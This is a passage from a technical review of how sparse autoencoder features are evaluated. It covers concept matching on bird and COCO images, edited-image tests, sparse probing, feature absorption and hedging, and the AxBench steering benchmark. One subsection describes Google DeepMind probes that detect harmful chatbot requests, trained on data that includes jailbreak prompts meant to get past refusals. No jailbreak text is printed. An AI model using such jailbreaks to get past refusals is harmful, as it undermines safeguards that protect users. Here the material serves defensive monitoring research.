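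On this adjusted score, coalitions consistently beat single latents. How the latents are chosen also matters. With 2,048 latents trained on COCO, one design scored 0.40 when the procedure could choose up to ten latents per object. Taking the ten latents with the highest individual F1 gave only 0.16, because they added many false alarms.

Subtracting the untrained autoencoder's score does not fully replace the use of test data. Klotz and colleagues train their autoencoders on the full training splits of CUB and COCO and match latents on the original datasets. They don't describe using separate images to choose a coalition and to score it. An untrained autoencoder gives a fair estimate of how much the search raises scores by chance, but it doesn't account for a trained autoencoder overfitting its training images. There are signs of such overfitting on CUB, where two of the designs reconstructed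 test images worse as their dictionaries grew.

### Changing one attribute at a time

Latents can also match a label by responding to something that accompanies the concept. In one dictionary, the latent matched to "sports ball" responded most strongly to four images about tennis, one of which showed no ball. Klotz and colleagues look for such errors using pairs of images meant to differ in only one respect.

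The image generator Flux 2 produced the pairs. For synCUB, it was given a photograph of a bird and a reference photograph showing, say, a spotted breast, with instructions to change only the breast pattern. This produced 2,933 usable pairs covering 43 attributes. For synCOCO, it removed every instance of one kind of object from a scene, which gave 2,534 usable pairs. synCOCO has no pairs made by adding objects, because the results would often be implausible, such as a car where a table had been.

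People checked every synCOCO pair, but only the synCUB pairs that an automatic classifier had flagged. In a later blind check of unflagged synCUB pairs, they rejected 10.7%, so roughly one in ten of the unflagged edits may be faulty.

The score for these pairs, TAPAScore (targeted attribute perturbation alignment score), uses the coalitions from the matching stage. Let $I_{\text{add}}$ be the coalition for the attribute that an edit adds, and let $z_i$ and $\hat z_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ fires before and after the edit, and 0 otherwise. The response for one pair is

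$$\delta_{\text{add}}=\max_{i\in I_{\text{add}}}\hat z_i-\max_{i\in I_{\text{add}}}z_i,$$

which is 1 if the coalition starts to fire, −1 if it stops and 0 if nothing changes. The response $\delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the attribute that the edit removes. With $\Delta$ for the averages over all pairs,

$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

For example, 100 edits might each turn a solid belly into a striped one. If the "striped" coalition starts to fire in 40 pairs and stops in 5, then $\Delta_{\text{add}}=0.35$. If the "solid" coalition stops in 30 and starts in 10, then $\Delta_{\text{rem}}=-0.20$, and the TAPAScore is 0.55. The maximum score is 2 for synCUB but 1 for synCOCO, which has no additions, so scores on the two sets are not comparable.

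**Checks against random features.** A useful measure of interpretability should at least separate a trained autoencoder from a random one, a check that researchers also apply to language models. Klotz and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. MATCHScore fell clearly in both cases, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. Three existing measures did worse:

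- The monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a latent are, hardly changed on either dataset.
- The feature monosemanticity score, which trains a predictor from latents to attributes, hardly changed on CUB but did fall on COCO.
- CKNNA, which measures whether images that are neighbours in the original activations remain neighbours in the latents, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

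The comparison is a little unfair to the first two, because their inventors did not design them to be averaged over a whole dictionary. Rocchi and colleagues found a similar failure in one of their own measures, the share of a concept bottleneck model's directions that a dictionary can rebuild by adding its own directions with positive weights. On DINOv2 activations for the ImageNet photographs, this share was 0.01 for a trained dictionary and 0.87 for a random one. Random directions point everywhere, so positive combinations of them can produce almost any direction. Their other measures, such as how well the latents' activations predict the bottleneck's concept values, favoured the trained dictionary.

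**Larger dictionaries.** Increasing dictionary size often improved matching but eventually worsened responses to the edits. Klotz and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder, which kept only the 32 largest latents for each image, on CLIP activations for CUB. Its adjusted matching score kept rising up to a dictionary size of 2,048 latents, but its TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, matching improved with size for all four designs before levelling off, while TAPAScore eventually fell for three of them. Across all designs and sizes, the two scores were positively correlated on the CUB bird images. On COCO they were nearly uncorrelated for coalitions and negatively correlated for single latents, so choosing a dictionary by its matching score could mean choosing one that responds worse to the edits.

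Feature splitting may explain why larger dictionaries did worse on edited images. A large dictionary may have separate latents for striped sparrows and striped wrens. Three such latents can match many labelled photographs, but they might not fire when a bird of another species is edited to have stripes. Edited images also look unnatural, which may lower the scores. A classifier trained directly on the labels had an F1 of 0.58 on original CUB images and 0.42 on edited ones. But every dictionary was tested on the same edited images, so this alone would not explain why the larger ones did worse.

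Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, and Rocchi and colleagues found the best compromise with about twice as many latents as the activation has entries. This advice may not apply to other models. With DINOv2 the declines were milder, and on synCUB the Matryoshka design, which trains several nested dictionaries at once, did best at the largest sizes.

Klotz and colleagues separately test whether latents respond *only* to the right edit, which TAPAScore does not measure. They count how often the coalitions for untouched attributes switch on or off, which happened in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. The paper calls these rates low, but the synCUB figure means that changing one attribute of a bird flips the coalitions for about a fifth of the others. Some of this is understandable, since attributes such as "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" may share a latent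 for yellow, but it still limits what one can conclude when a coalition fires.

### Familiar birds with unfamiliar markings

Concept bottleneck models should do better on these tests, because they learn from the concept labels directly. They detect attributes in ordinary CUB test photographs with about 96% accuracy. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kind of model on images of birds with one unusual attribute, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

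When prompted for a blue jay with a yellow crown, image generators tend to produce an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generate two images at once from the same random noise, one of the blue jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. At each step, the method averages the two processes wherever they nearly agree, and it weakens this link as the images take shape. It then discards the second image. For each combination of species and attribute, they made 500 images and kept the 50 that another vision model scored as most likely to show the new attribute. After people checked samples and removed unreliable combinations, 38,400 images remained, covering 33 species and 32 attributes.

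| | Accuracy on ordinary CUB test images | Detects the inserted attribute | Still predicts the removed attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, parts trained independently | 95.9% | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| Bottleneck, parts trained jointly | 96.1% | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| Separate network for each concept | 78.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Concept embedding model | 77.9% | 45.7% | 12.8% |
| People | 79.4% | 94.0% | 3.2% |

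Bader and colleagues stress that every model detects the inserted attribute less often than a coin flip would. This can mislead, because a model that nearly always answers "no" will also fall below 50%, as the separate networks do. Comparing the last two columns is more informative. It shows that the two standard bottlenecks predict the removed attribute more often than the inserted one. For the blue jay with a yellow crown, one of them produced exactly the list of concepts for an ordinary blue jay. The concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number, responds to the changes but misses more than half of the inserted attributes.

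The models are unlikely to fail merely because the images are artificial. People see the new attributes easily, and Bader and colleagues used only species that a standard bird classifier had recognised in each of 20 generated images.

The labels provide a better explanation. Following Koh and colleagues, researchers usually give every photograph of a species the same attributes, decided by majority vote. A network can then score perfectly by recognising the species and reproducing its list, without using the bird's crown or belly. Ordinary test photographs cannot reveal this shortcut, because they show the same species with the same lists. High accuracy on them is good evidence that a model will predict the right labels for more birds of those species, but weak evidence that its "yellow crown" unit detects yellow crowns.

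Even after training on labels for individual photographs, the independently trained bottleneck detected only 32.8% of inserted attributes. Much larger training sets helped only somewhat. Bader and colleagues also tested six CLIP-type models by having them choose the best description from a list, such as the possible crown colours. The models picked the inserted attribute 39% to 47% of the time, compared with 9% by chance and 92% for people, and picked the removed one 18% to 27% of the time. This matters for autoencoders trained on CLIP because a dictionary cannot recover a distinction that the activations lack. However, the test may understate what the activations contain, since it depends on how well CLIP matches images to words.

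### Beyond concept accuracy

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) combines SUB with other measures and applies them to six supervised bottleneck models. Five of the six predicted concepts on CUB with 95% or 96% accuracy, but all six detected only 28% to 34% of the inserted attributes. Its concept embedding model had much higher ordinary concept accuracy than the one Bader and colleagues tested (96% against about 80%), but detected fewer of the inserted attributes on SUB (33% against 46%). The two groups trained their models differently, so the cause of this difference is uncertain.

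Another measure in the suite checks whether a concept prediction depends on the right part of the image. It takes a map of the pixels that influenced the prediction and computes the share of influence inside the region that annotators marked for the concept. With Grad-CAM, a common way to make such maps, this share was 26% to 40% on CUB and 6% or 7% on Pascal-Part, a dataset with labels for the parts of objects. Small parts produce low scores, because a map spread evenly over the image would score only the fraction of the image that the region covers. The scores also depend on the mapping method. On CUB, the basic bottleneck scored 28% with Grad-CAM and 65% with a variant of it, and some pairs of mapping methods ranked the six models in unrelated orders.

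Alshami and colleagues measure leakage, which is how much more a predicted concept reveals about the final answer than the true concept does. Models that pass on only a yes or no for each concept leaked almost nothing, while those that pass on graded values leaked more. On PartImageNet, which has only 40 part concepts for 158 classes, a classifier given the true concepts reached about 12% accuracy. The yes-or-no models reached 9% or 10%, but the basic bottleneck with graded values reached 71%, close to the 77% of an ordinary network. The named concepts cannot account for most of that 71%, so the graded values must carry other information about the class, even though the model's concept accuracy was 99%.

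This undermines a main attraction of bottleneck models, which is that a user can correct a concept and see the answer change for the stated reason. The yes-or-no models are more trustworthy in this respect but of little use when the concept list is too short for the task.

Alshami and colleagues also evaluate five bottleneck models that discover their concepts without labels, three of them with sparse autoencoders. One measure takes the 15 images that activate a feature most strongly, represents the influential regions with DINOv2 features and checks whether they fall into clearly separate groups. By this measure, the two models with Matryoshka autoencoders had the fewest features with several meanings. An older measure, based on a language model's descriptions of the same kind of evidence, ranked those two among the worst. Both measures correlated with human judgments, the visual one more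 strongly, but they use only the strongest activations, where the Golden Gate Bridge latent also looks most specific.

### What the annotations allow

All these scores depend on label quality. Bader and colleagues found that, for 17 attributes, the labels for individual CUB photographs agreed with the species labels only 57.5% of the time. Suppose a latent fires on exactly the birds with striped breasts, but annotators marked the stripes in only 60% of those photographs. Its precision is 0.6 and its recall is 1, so a perfect detector gets an F1 of 0.75.

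A low score can therefore result from a problem with the feature or with the labels, and telling which requires looking at the images. Klotz and colleagues did this for a few attributes. The images that most strongly activated the latents for "striped breast" showed stripes, although one image lacked the label. For "orange upperparts", three of the top four images showed birds that were orange underneath. Those labels were right, and the latents had responded to the colour but not its position. For "purple underparts", none of the top four images showed the attribute, probably because few birds in the dataset have it.

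The list of concepts also limits what matching can measure. Bau and colleagues could not credit a unit whose concept was missing from Broden, and the same applies to latents. COCO has 80 objects, and each coalition has at most three latents, so a dictionary of 4,096 can have at most 240 latents in its coalitions. The matching score does not depend on what the other 3,856 or more represent.

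## Sparse probes on 113 classification tasks

A text usually has only one label, such as whether a message is spam or a sentence is grammatical, while a bird photograph can have hundreds of attribute labels. Researchers who test features of language models therefore often use ordinary text classification datasets and treat each label as a concept. They mainly use k-sparse probing, which measures how well a few latents can replace a linear probe.

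### From one neuron to k latents

The method has four steps:

1. Run the training texts through the model and the dictionary, and record how strongly each latent fires.
2. Rank the latents by how well each separates the two classes, for example by the difference between its mean strength on positive and on negative texts, ignoring the sign.
3. Keep the top $k$ latents and fit a linear probe to their strengths by logistic regression, with one weight per latent.
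4. Score this small probe on test texts.

Ranking latents one at a time avoids testing every combination, since 16,384 latents form about 134 million pairs and far more sets of three or four. However, the two best latents may be near-duplicates and so make a poor pair. The probe's weights can be negative, so a latent that fires on negative examples can also help. In the task of classifying whether a historical figure is male, for example, the best single latent responds to references to women.

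In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) developed the method for neurons. They probed seven language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 properties, such as a file's programming language or a person's occupation. High accuracy at $k=1$ suggests that the network has a unit dedicated to the property. For example, setting the French-text neuron in the smallest model to zero raised the loss on French by 8% on average and hardly changed the loss on other text. In the largest model, which has over 40 times as many neurons, ablating one such neuron raised the loss on French by only 0.2%, so a neuron can detect a property very well and still have little effect on the model's output.

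A high score at $k=1$ also reflects the neuron's behavior only on the kinds of text in the dataset. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that almost perfectly separated compound words such as "prime factors" from similar phrases, but fired on many unrelated phrases in a larger body of text. Another neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its firings. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the negatives to lower the score.

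Accuracy may be poor at $k=1$ and good at $k=3$ for several reasons. Three neurons that each respond to many things may jointly encode one property, as Gurnee and colleagues found for "social security". The property may be a union, such as "athlete" where the network has a neuron for each sport. Or it may be a combination of properties, such as being a living female footballer.

### Adding a method to the toolbox

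Kantamneni and colleagues apply k-sparse probing to autoencoders on 113 yes-or-no datasets. Some tasks are as simple as spotting the phrase "living room", while others require judging whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For each text, the researchers take the activation of Gemma-2-9B at the last token, in the layer where ordinary probes work best. The test sets contain 1,945 examples on average.

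The baselines are five methods that work on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The SAE probes use 16 or 128 latents from dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 or one million. In preliminary tests, dictionary size hardly affected the scores, but using more latents in the probe improved them on almost every task.

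Kantamneni and colleagues ask what a researcher who already has the five ordinary methods would gain from SAE probes. For any set of methods $P$, let $p^*(P)$ be the one with the highest AUROC on validation data. If $B$ contains the ordinary methods and $S$ the SAE probes, the gain on a task is

$$\text{gain}=\text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*(B\cup S)\big)-\text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*(B)\big).$$

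The gain is zero if an ordinary method scores best on the validation data. It is negative if an SAE probe scores best there by luck and then does worse on the test data.

This is a fairer question than which method is better on average, because a method that loses on average can still be useful on some tasks. For example, if an SAE probe beats the best ordinary probe by 0.05 on 20 of 100 tasks and loses by 0.03 on the other 80, it is worse by 0.014 on average. But a researcher who could identify those 20 tasks in advance, and used the SAE probe only on them, would gain an average of 0.010 across all 100 tasks.

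Test scores cannot be used to identify those tasks. If two methods are equally good, and each test score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, always keeping the higher score produces an apparent gain of $0.02/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.011. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Subhash and Josh, the paper's two lead authors, recount that SAE probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets until the two chose the methods by validation score.

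| Condition | What changes | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | toolbox with and without SAE probes | slight average loss |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | toolbox with and without SAE probes | no average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples are positive | toolbox with and without SAE probes | no average gain |
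| Noisy labels | up to half of the training labels are flipped | one SAE probe against logistic regression | no average gain |
| Shifted distribution | test texts differ in kind, on eight tasks | one SAE probe against logistic regression | often worse |

Under ordinary conditions, an SAE probe scored best on the validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks. Ordinary probes often left little room for improvement. Twenty-one of the tasks involve compound words, and ordinary probes score almost perfectly on many of them. These closely related tasks also have a large effect on an unweighted average.

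The harder conditions are more informative because Kantamneni and colleagues chose them as cases where a dictionary should help. With few or unreliable labels, a linear probe can easily learn a bad direction, and a ready-made list of sensible directions might prevent this. With very few examples, most methods have perfect validation scores and the tie-breaking rule favours SAE probes, so the test is close to a direct comparison between SAE probes and the other methods. SAE probes still did not improve results on average. Results were similar on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, although the researchers did not repeat the test with shifted texts.

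The researchers also investigated why SAE probes performed poorly on shifted texts. To test whether the probes relied on irrelevant latents, they had a language model rank eight latents by relevance and removed the least relevant. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it. Relevant latents could also fail on shifted texts. The one for "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts and 0.64 on French translations. When the researchers tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French.

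One earlier result had favoured autoencoders. Researchers at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset when they took each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, instead of its value at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this too, and the share of tasks that SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But this version of the SAE probe could use the whole text and the ordinary probes could not. They therefore added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to. With $x_t$ for the activation at token $t$, its score is

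$$\sum_t a_t\,(x_t\cdot v),\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s\cdot q}},$$

where training sets both $q$, which decides how much each token counts, and $v$, which reads the concept. The SAE probes' share of wins then fell to 8.7%. These percentages would fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 tasks, although the paper describes a sample of 60. Either way, they depend on a handful of tasks, but they do show how a weak baseline can create an apparent advantage.

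Across eight autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024, probing scores rose slightly with publication date, but the trend was not statistically significant. Chanin's audit of autoencoder benchmarks gives another reason to distrust small gaps between designs, since on many measures retraining alone changes which design ranks first.

### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested autoencoders on detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, a task with a direct use in AI safety. They trained probes on harmful and harmless requests to the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. They added jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, to some of the harmful requests. They also made harmful-looking requests innocent, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The out-of-distribution test used different datasets, jailbreaks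 and innocent tasks.

An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on both the training and validation data and 0.999 out of distribution. No single latent could fit even the training data well. Probes on roughly five to 20 latents did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompts but noticeably worse than the linear probe out of distribution. The team had expected the opposite, because a probe with few inputs should have less room to pick up shortcuts. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

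Because the linear probe scored 0.999, the task can show that these dictionaries fall short but could not have shown that they were better. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the autoencoder, because the team had used latents to clean the data. One of the best latents for separating the two classes seemed to respond to question marks, and the team found that only the harmless examples contained questions. Removing such shortcuts presumably helped the linear probe to generalise.

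Some of the loss comes from the dictionary as a whole rather than from the choice of a few latents. Smith and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the autoencoder's reconstructed activations, which draw on every latent at once. Compared with a probe on the original activations, it performed 0.0018 worse on familiar prompts and 0.048 worse out of distribution, so the information lost in reconstruction mattered mainly when the prompts changed.

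Preserving more information would not necessarily fix k-sparse probes. Deshpande proves that two reconstructions can have the same error and sparsity but preserve different concepts for a linear probe. An extra loss term reduced this damage to concepts by about 11% in GPT-2 small without increasing the reconstruction error. But in a matched pair of autoencoders for Pythia, the extra term did not improve probes limited to a few latents. A dictionary may preserve a concept but spread it over too many latents for a small probe to use.

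Smith and colleagues say that their result alone would not have changed their plans, but together with other negative findings, it led them to give fundamental work on autoencoders a lower priority. By the end of the year, the team had changed direction more broadly. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes a move from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to using methods that the team can test on concrete tasks.

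### The S latent that misses "short"

A latent may fail to match harmful intent because the concept is vague. Chanin and colleagues tested a precise concept, the first letter of a word. They prompted models for a word's first letter and recorded the activation at the word itself. They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. They then looked for the latent whose direction was closest to each probe's. None of the dictionaries they compared matched the probes' F1 scores.

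The S latent does not fire on "short", which shows one way in which they fell behind. The linear probe detects the S, and the model can spell the word. A "short" latent fires instead. It overlaps with the S probe only about a fifth as much as the main S latent does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it supplies roughly the same amount of the S direction. Ablating this latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to give the right letter. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the S direction from the latent before ablating it.

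This happens because one latent that combines "starts with S" and "short" incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two separate latents, just as "blue square" did compared with "blue" and "square". In a small simulation, an autoencoder recovered four features perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature did not activate wherever the specific one was present.

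Looking at the texts on which a latent fires most strongly cannot reveal this problem. All the words on the S latent's list begin with S, and "short" is simply absent. A probe helps by providing an independent list of the words for which the activation contains the letter. Chanin and colleagues turn this into an absorption rate:

1. Find the latents for a letter with k-sparse probing, adding another as long as it raises F1 by more than 0.03. The letter L, for example, can have one latent for capitals and one for lower case.
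2. List the words that the linear probe gets right but on which all of these latents are silent.
3. Ablate the latents that do fire on each of these words. Count the word as absorbed if one latent has a clearly larger effect than any other and its direction overlaps with the probe's.
4. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe gets right.

The measured absorption rate is probably too low, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed letter or the main latent still fires weakly. The metric also does not work in the later layers of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already copied the letter to another token. Even so, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries.

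Making the dictionary smaller brings a different problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that an autoencoder with too few latents mixes related features together. Suppose it has one latent for two perpendicular features, "bridge" and "Golden Gate". "Bridge" occurs alone in 30% of activations, both occur in 10%, and "Golden Gate" never occurs alone. If the latent reads and writes along a single direction, at an angle $\theta$ from "bridge" towards "Golden Gate", its average error is

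$$0.3\sin^2\theta+0.1\,(1-\sin2\theta).$$

A pure "bridge" latent has $\theta=0$ and an error of 0.10. The lowest error, 0.07, is at about 17 degrees, so training produces a "bridge" latent with some "Golden Gate" mixed in. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent instead includes a negative amount of the missing feature.

To test for hedging in real dictionaries, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training it. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the directions that the new latents learn to represent. This happened more than expected by chance at every dictionary size tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, although the effect was much weaker in the larger dictionaries. Shrinking a dictionary to reduce absorption therefore makes hedging worse, and no size avoids both problems.

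Chanin and colleagues suspect that hedging is a main reason why autoencoders perform worse than probes, but they have not shown this directly. Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary size made almost no difference to probing scores. The effects of hedging and absorption may cancel out as dictionary size changes, or neither may matter much on most of the 113 tasks.

Newer designs are meant to reduce these problems. Matryoshka autoencoders, whose small inner dictionaries must reconstruct activations on their own, absorb less but hedge more. Giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss improved sparse probing and some other measures. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns specific latents to more general parents and lets each fire only when its parent does. A "short" latent assigned to the S latent, for example, could no longer fire without it. This design matches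 or beats earlier ones on absorption at many sizes, but it still has to learn which latents belong together.

### Should a dictionary beat a probe?

Defenders of autoencoders can reply that the comparison favors linear probes. Training fits a probe's direction to the label it will be tested on, while the dictionary's directions are fixed before anyone supplies a label. Latents can therefore lose to a probe and still be meaningful. Smith and colleagues accept that a loss on familiar data is unsurprising. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give only a mild advantage.

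The reply is weaker where labels are scarce, since scarcity should handicap the probe. But scarce labels also make it hard to tell the right latent from those that match by chance, so failure with ten labels may mean only that the wrong latent was selected. That does not explain why SAE probes also brought no average gain with several hundred labels.

Judging the latents by the results on shifted texts also assumes that a classifier built from a few understandable concepts will generalise better than one that uses the whole activation. This is plausible but unproven, and it is a claim about classifiers in general rather than about autoencoders. Smith and colleagues say that in hindsight they are unsure whether even an ideal dictionary should beat a linear probe out of distribution. If the assumption is false, doing worse than a linear probe on shifted texts is weak evidence about the latents.

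The first-letter test is much harder to dismiss because it doesn't require the S latent to outperform another method. The probe only establishes that the information is present, and the latent then fails to match its description. The "living room" latent similarly fails to fire on French text, although adding "in English" to its description would fix the mismatch.

By the same reasoning, a latent's own score matters more than the gap between its score and a probe's. A latent for basketball had an AUROC of 0.94 at identifying basketball players, which is good evidence that it is related to basketball. But high scores need checking too. One latent scored about 0.99 on each of three tasks about different news categories, and Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was responding to text length.

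These contests also don't test the case where a dictionary should be most useful, which is when nobody knows which label to collect. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 but fired mainly on punctuation. This led the researchers to discover that the ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often. They later got the same clue from logistic regression by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it scored highest. Subhash and Josh still found the dictionary considerably easier to use, and think the logistic regression could miss a shortcut that is only the second or third most important. They suggest that autoencoders might do better on a benchmark that gives people a short time to do many such investigations.

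## AxBench: detecting and steering 500 named concepts

The 113 classification tasks only test whether latents can detect a concept. AxBench, which Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, also tests whether they can make a model write about it. The benchmark covers two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. Sparse autoencoders did poorly at both detection and steering. Researchers have replied in several later papers that latents can steer well if they are chosen or labeled differently.

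### From a label to a set of texts

AxBench takes its concepts from the machine-written labels of Gemma Scope's latents, which the public website Neuronpedia lists. One such label is "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". To test the latent with this label, Wu and colleagues need texts that contain the concept and texts that do not:

1. GPT-4o mini decides whether the concept belongs to ordinary text, code or mathematics. This one would count as ordinary text.
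2. It then answers 72 instructions of that kind and works the concept into each answer, if possible without using words from the label. These answers are the positive training examples.
3. The Gemma model under study answers instructions of all three kinds without being told about the concept. Its answers provide the 72 negative training examples.
4. Both models repeat this with new instructions to make the test examples.
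5. For the test data only, GPT-4o mini also writes hard negatives. It lists up to ten words related to the concept, looks for a second, unrelated meaning of each, and writes answers that use the word in that other sense.

For the enjoyable-experiences concept, the list in step 5 might include "treat", and a hard negative could then explain how doctors treat an infection. GPT-4o mini has instructions to skip this step if a concept is very broad or a specific technical term, so some concepts have few or no hard negatives. Each concept has about 72 test examples on average.

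The 144 training examples for a concept cost less than a cent, partly because all the concepts for a layer share the same ordinary negatives. The dataset's totals imply that only 216 of these shared texts are used for training. Any oddity in them affects all 500 tasks, so the average over the tasks is less certain than it would be if the results were independent.

### What the detection scores measure

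Each method gives every token a score, such as how strongly a latent fires. Because the labels apply to whole texts, AxBench combines the token scores into one number per text. The paper's methods section describes taking the maximum over the tokens, but its results section describes taking the mean.

Scoring texts by their mean activation instead of their maximum can reverse their ranking. Suppose a latent fires at strength 8 on a single token of one 100-token text, and at strength 1 on 20 tokens of another. The first text has the higher maximum (8 against 1), but the second has the higher mean (0.2 against 0.08). The maximum suits concepts that appear in a single word, while the mean suits those that run through a whole text, such as positive sentiment.

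Averaged over all concepts and layers, difference in means had an AUROC of 0.942 and a linear probe had 0.940. SAE latents chosen by matching labels had 0.695, compared with 0.917 for SAE-A, which picks latents using the training examples.

Both cases use the same dictionaries and test texts, so the gain of 0.222 comes entirely from choosing different latents. The labels therefore caused most of the original shortfall. The results for individual layers support this, with labelled latents scoring between 0.631 and 0.755 and SAE-A scoring between 0.907 and 0.924 across the four layers. The low score still applies to anyone who finds latents by searching their labels.

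It is less clear what the 0.917 shows about the latents. Luck in the search cannot explain it, because the test texts are new. But the bag-of-words classifier, which only counts words, scored almost as high, at 0.914. Its success is partly legitimate, since many labels describe a type of word and counting words is a sensible way to detect those. The rest may come from differences in style between GPT-4o mini and Gemma.

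The hard negatives should have been difficult for a classifier that only counts words. If it could not distinguish them from positives at all, it could reach 0.914 only if they made up at most 17% of the negatives. So either hard negatives are rare or the classifier can recognize them by their other words. The second explanation is plausible because a hard negative needs only one related word, while a positive example may contain several.

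In either case, the test does little to distinguish methods that detect meaning from those that detect vocabulary. SAE-A beat the word counter by only 0.003, and difference in means by 0.028. The highest achievable score is also uncertain. A language model that was given the concept in words and rated its presence in each text from 0 to 2 had an AUROC of only 0.929, although such a coarse scale produces many ties.

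### How AxBench scores steering

To steer the model, Wu and colleagues add a multiple of the concept direction $\mathbf{w}$ to the activation $h$ of each token:

$$h' = h + s\,m\,\mathbf{w}$$

Here $m$ is the highest activation on record for that direction, and $s$ is one of 14 factors that set the strength. For each concept and factor, the steered model answers ten everyday instructions that have nothing to do with the concept. GPT-4o mini gives each answer a score of 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it contains the concept ($C$), whether it relates to the instruction ($I$) and whether it is fluent ($F$). The overall score is their harmonic mean,

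$$\text{score}=\frac{3}{\tfrac1C+\tfrac1I+\tfrac1F},$$

or zero if any of the three is zero. An answer that repeats "joy joy joy" may get full marks for the concept, but a fluency score of 0 reduces the total to 0. With an ordinary mean, it could still get 1.33 for scores of 2, 2 and 0.

Weak steering may not introduce the concept, but stronger steering made answers less relevant to the instruction for every method. Wu and colleagues therefore choose the best strength for each concept on five of the instructions and report the score on the other five.

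The paper gives sample answers for the enjoyable-experiences concept, where the instruction was to explain natural selection. A model prompted to be positive wrote a warm but accurate explanation, which scored 1 for the concept and 2 each for relevance and fluency, or 1.5 overall. A model steered with the latent wrote that natural selection "was a resounding success" and praised the participants' enthusiasm. That answer scored 1 for the concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency, or 1.2 overall.

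| Method | Source of the direction | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | none; the concept is given in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | none; training changes the model | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | trained for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | labelled examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
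| SAE-A | latent that best detects the concept in the training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | labelled examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |

An average of 0.165 is very low, about what a method would get if one answer in seven scored 1.2 and the rest scored zero.

Prompting is the natural choice for someone who wants text about a concept, but it is a poor standard for judging whether latents are meaningful. Gemma's developers trained it to follow instructions but not to respond to artificial changes in its activations. Difference in means is a fairer comparison because it uses the same intervention at the same layer with a different direction. It scored higher than the labelled latents on 59% of concepts, counting ties as half.

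Wu and colleagues introduce ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to make the positive training texts more likely when added to the activations. Its steering score of 0.543 is more than three times that of the latents. Adding a single direction can therefore steer these models moderately well, so the latents' poor results are not simply due to a limit of this kind of intervention.

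### Why good detectors can steer badly

Switching from SAE to SAE-A raised the detection score by 0.222 but slightly lowered the steering score. The linear probe detected concepts almost as well as the best method but steered worse than both SAE and SAE-A.

For example, suppose one entry of an activation contains the concept plus some noise, and a second entry contains the same noise alone. A probe with direction $(1,-1)$ subtracts the second entry from the first, which cancels the noise and detects the concept perfectly. But the concept changes only the first entry, so the natural steering direction is $(1,0)$. Steering with $(1,-1)$ would also change the second entry. Difference in means finds $(1,0)$ because the noise averages out.

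The tuning may have widened the gap. Wu and colleagues chose the training settings for the probe and ReFT-r1 by detection score, so other settings might have produced better steering. The autoencoders were already trained, but Wu and colleagues still had to choose how to intervene with them. Templeton and colleagues had fixed a latent at a chosen value instead of adding its direction to the activation. When Wu and colleagues tried fixing the latent, the average steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.088.

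Wu and colleagues conclude that directions learned from labels can replace a dictionary at lower cost. They trained difference in means and ReFT-r1 on about 16,000 concepts, and the training texts for these would cost at most about $130 at the price they quote. This weakens the argument that only an autoencoder can supply directions in bulk. The supervised methods produced better directions, but their list of concepts came from the labels of an autoencoder's latents, so they still relied on an unsupervised method to find the concepts.

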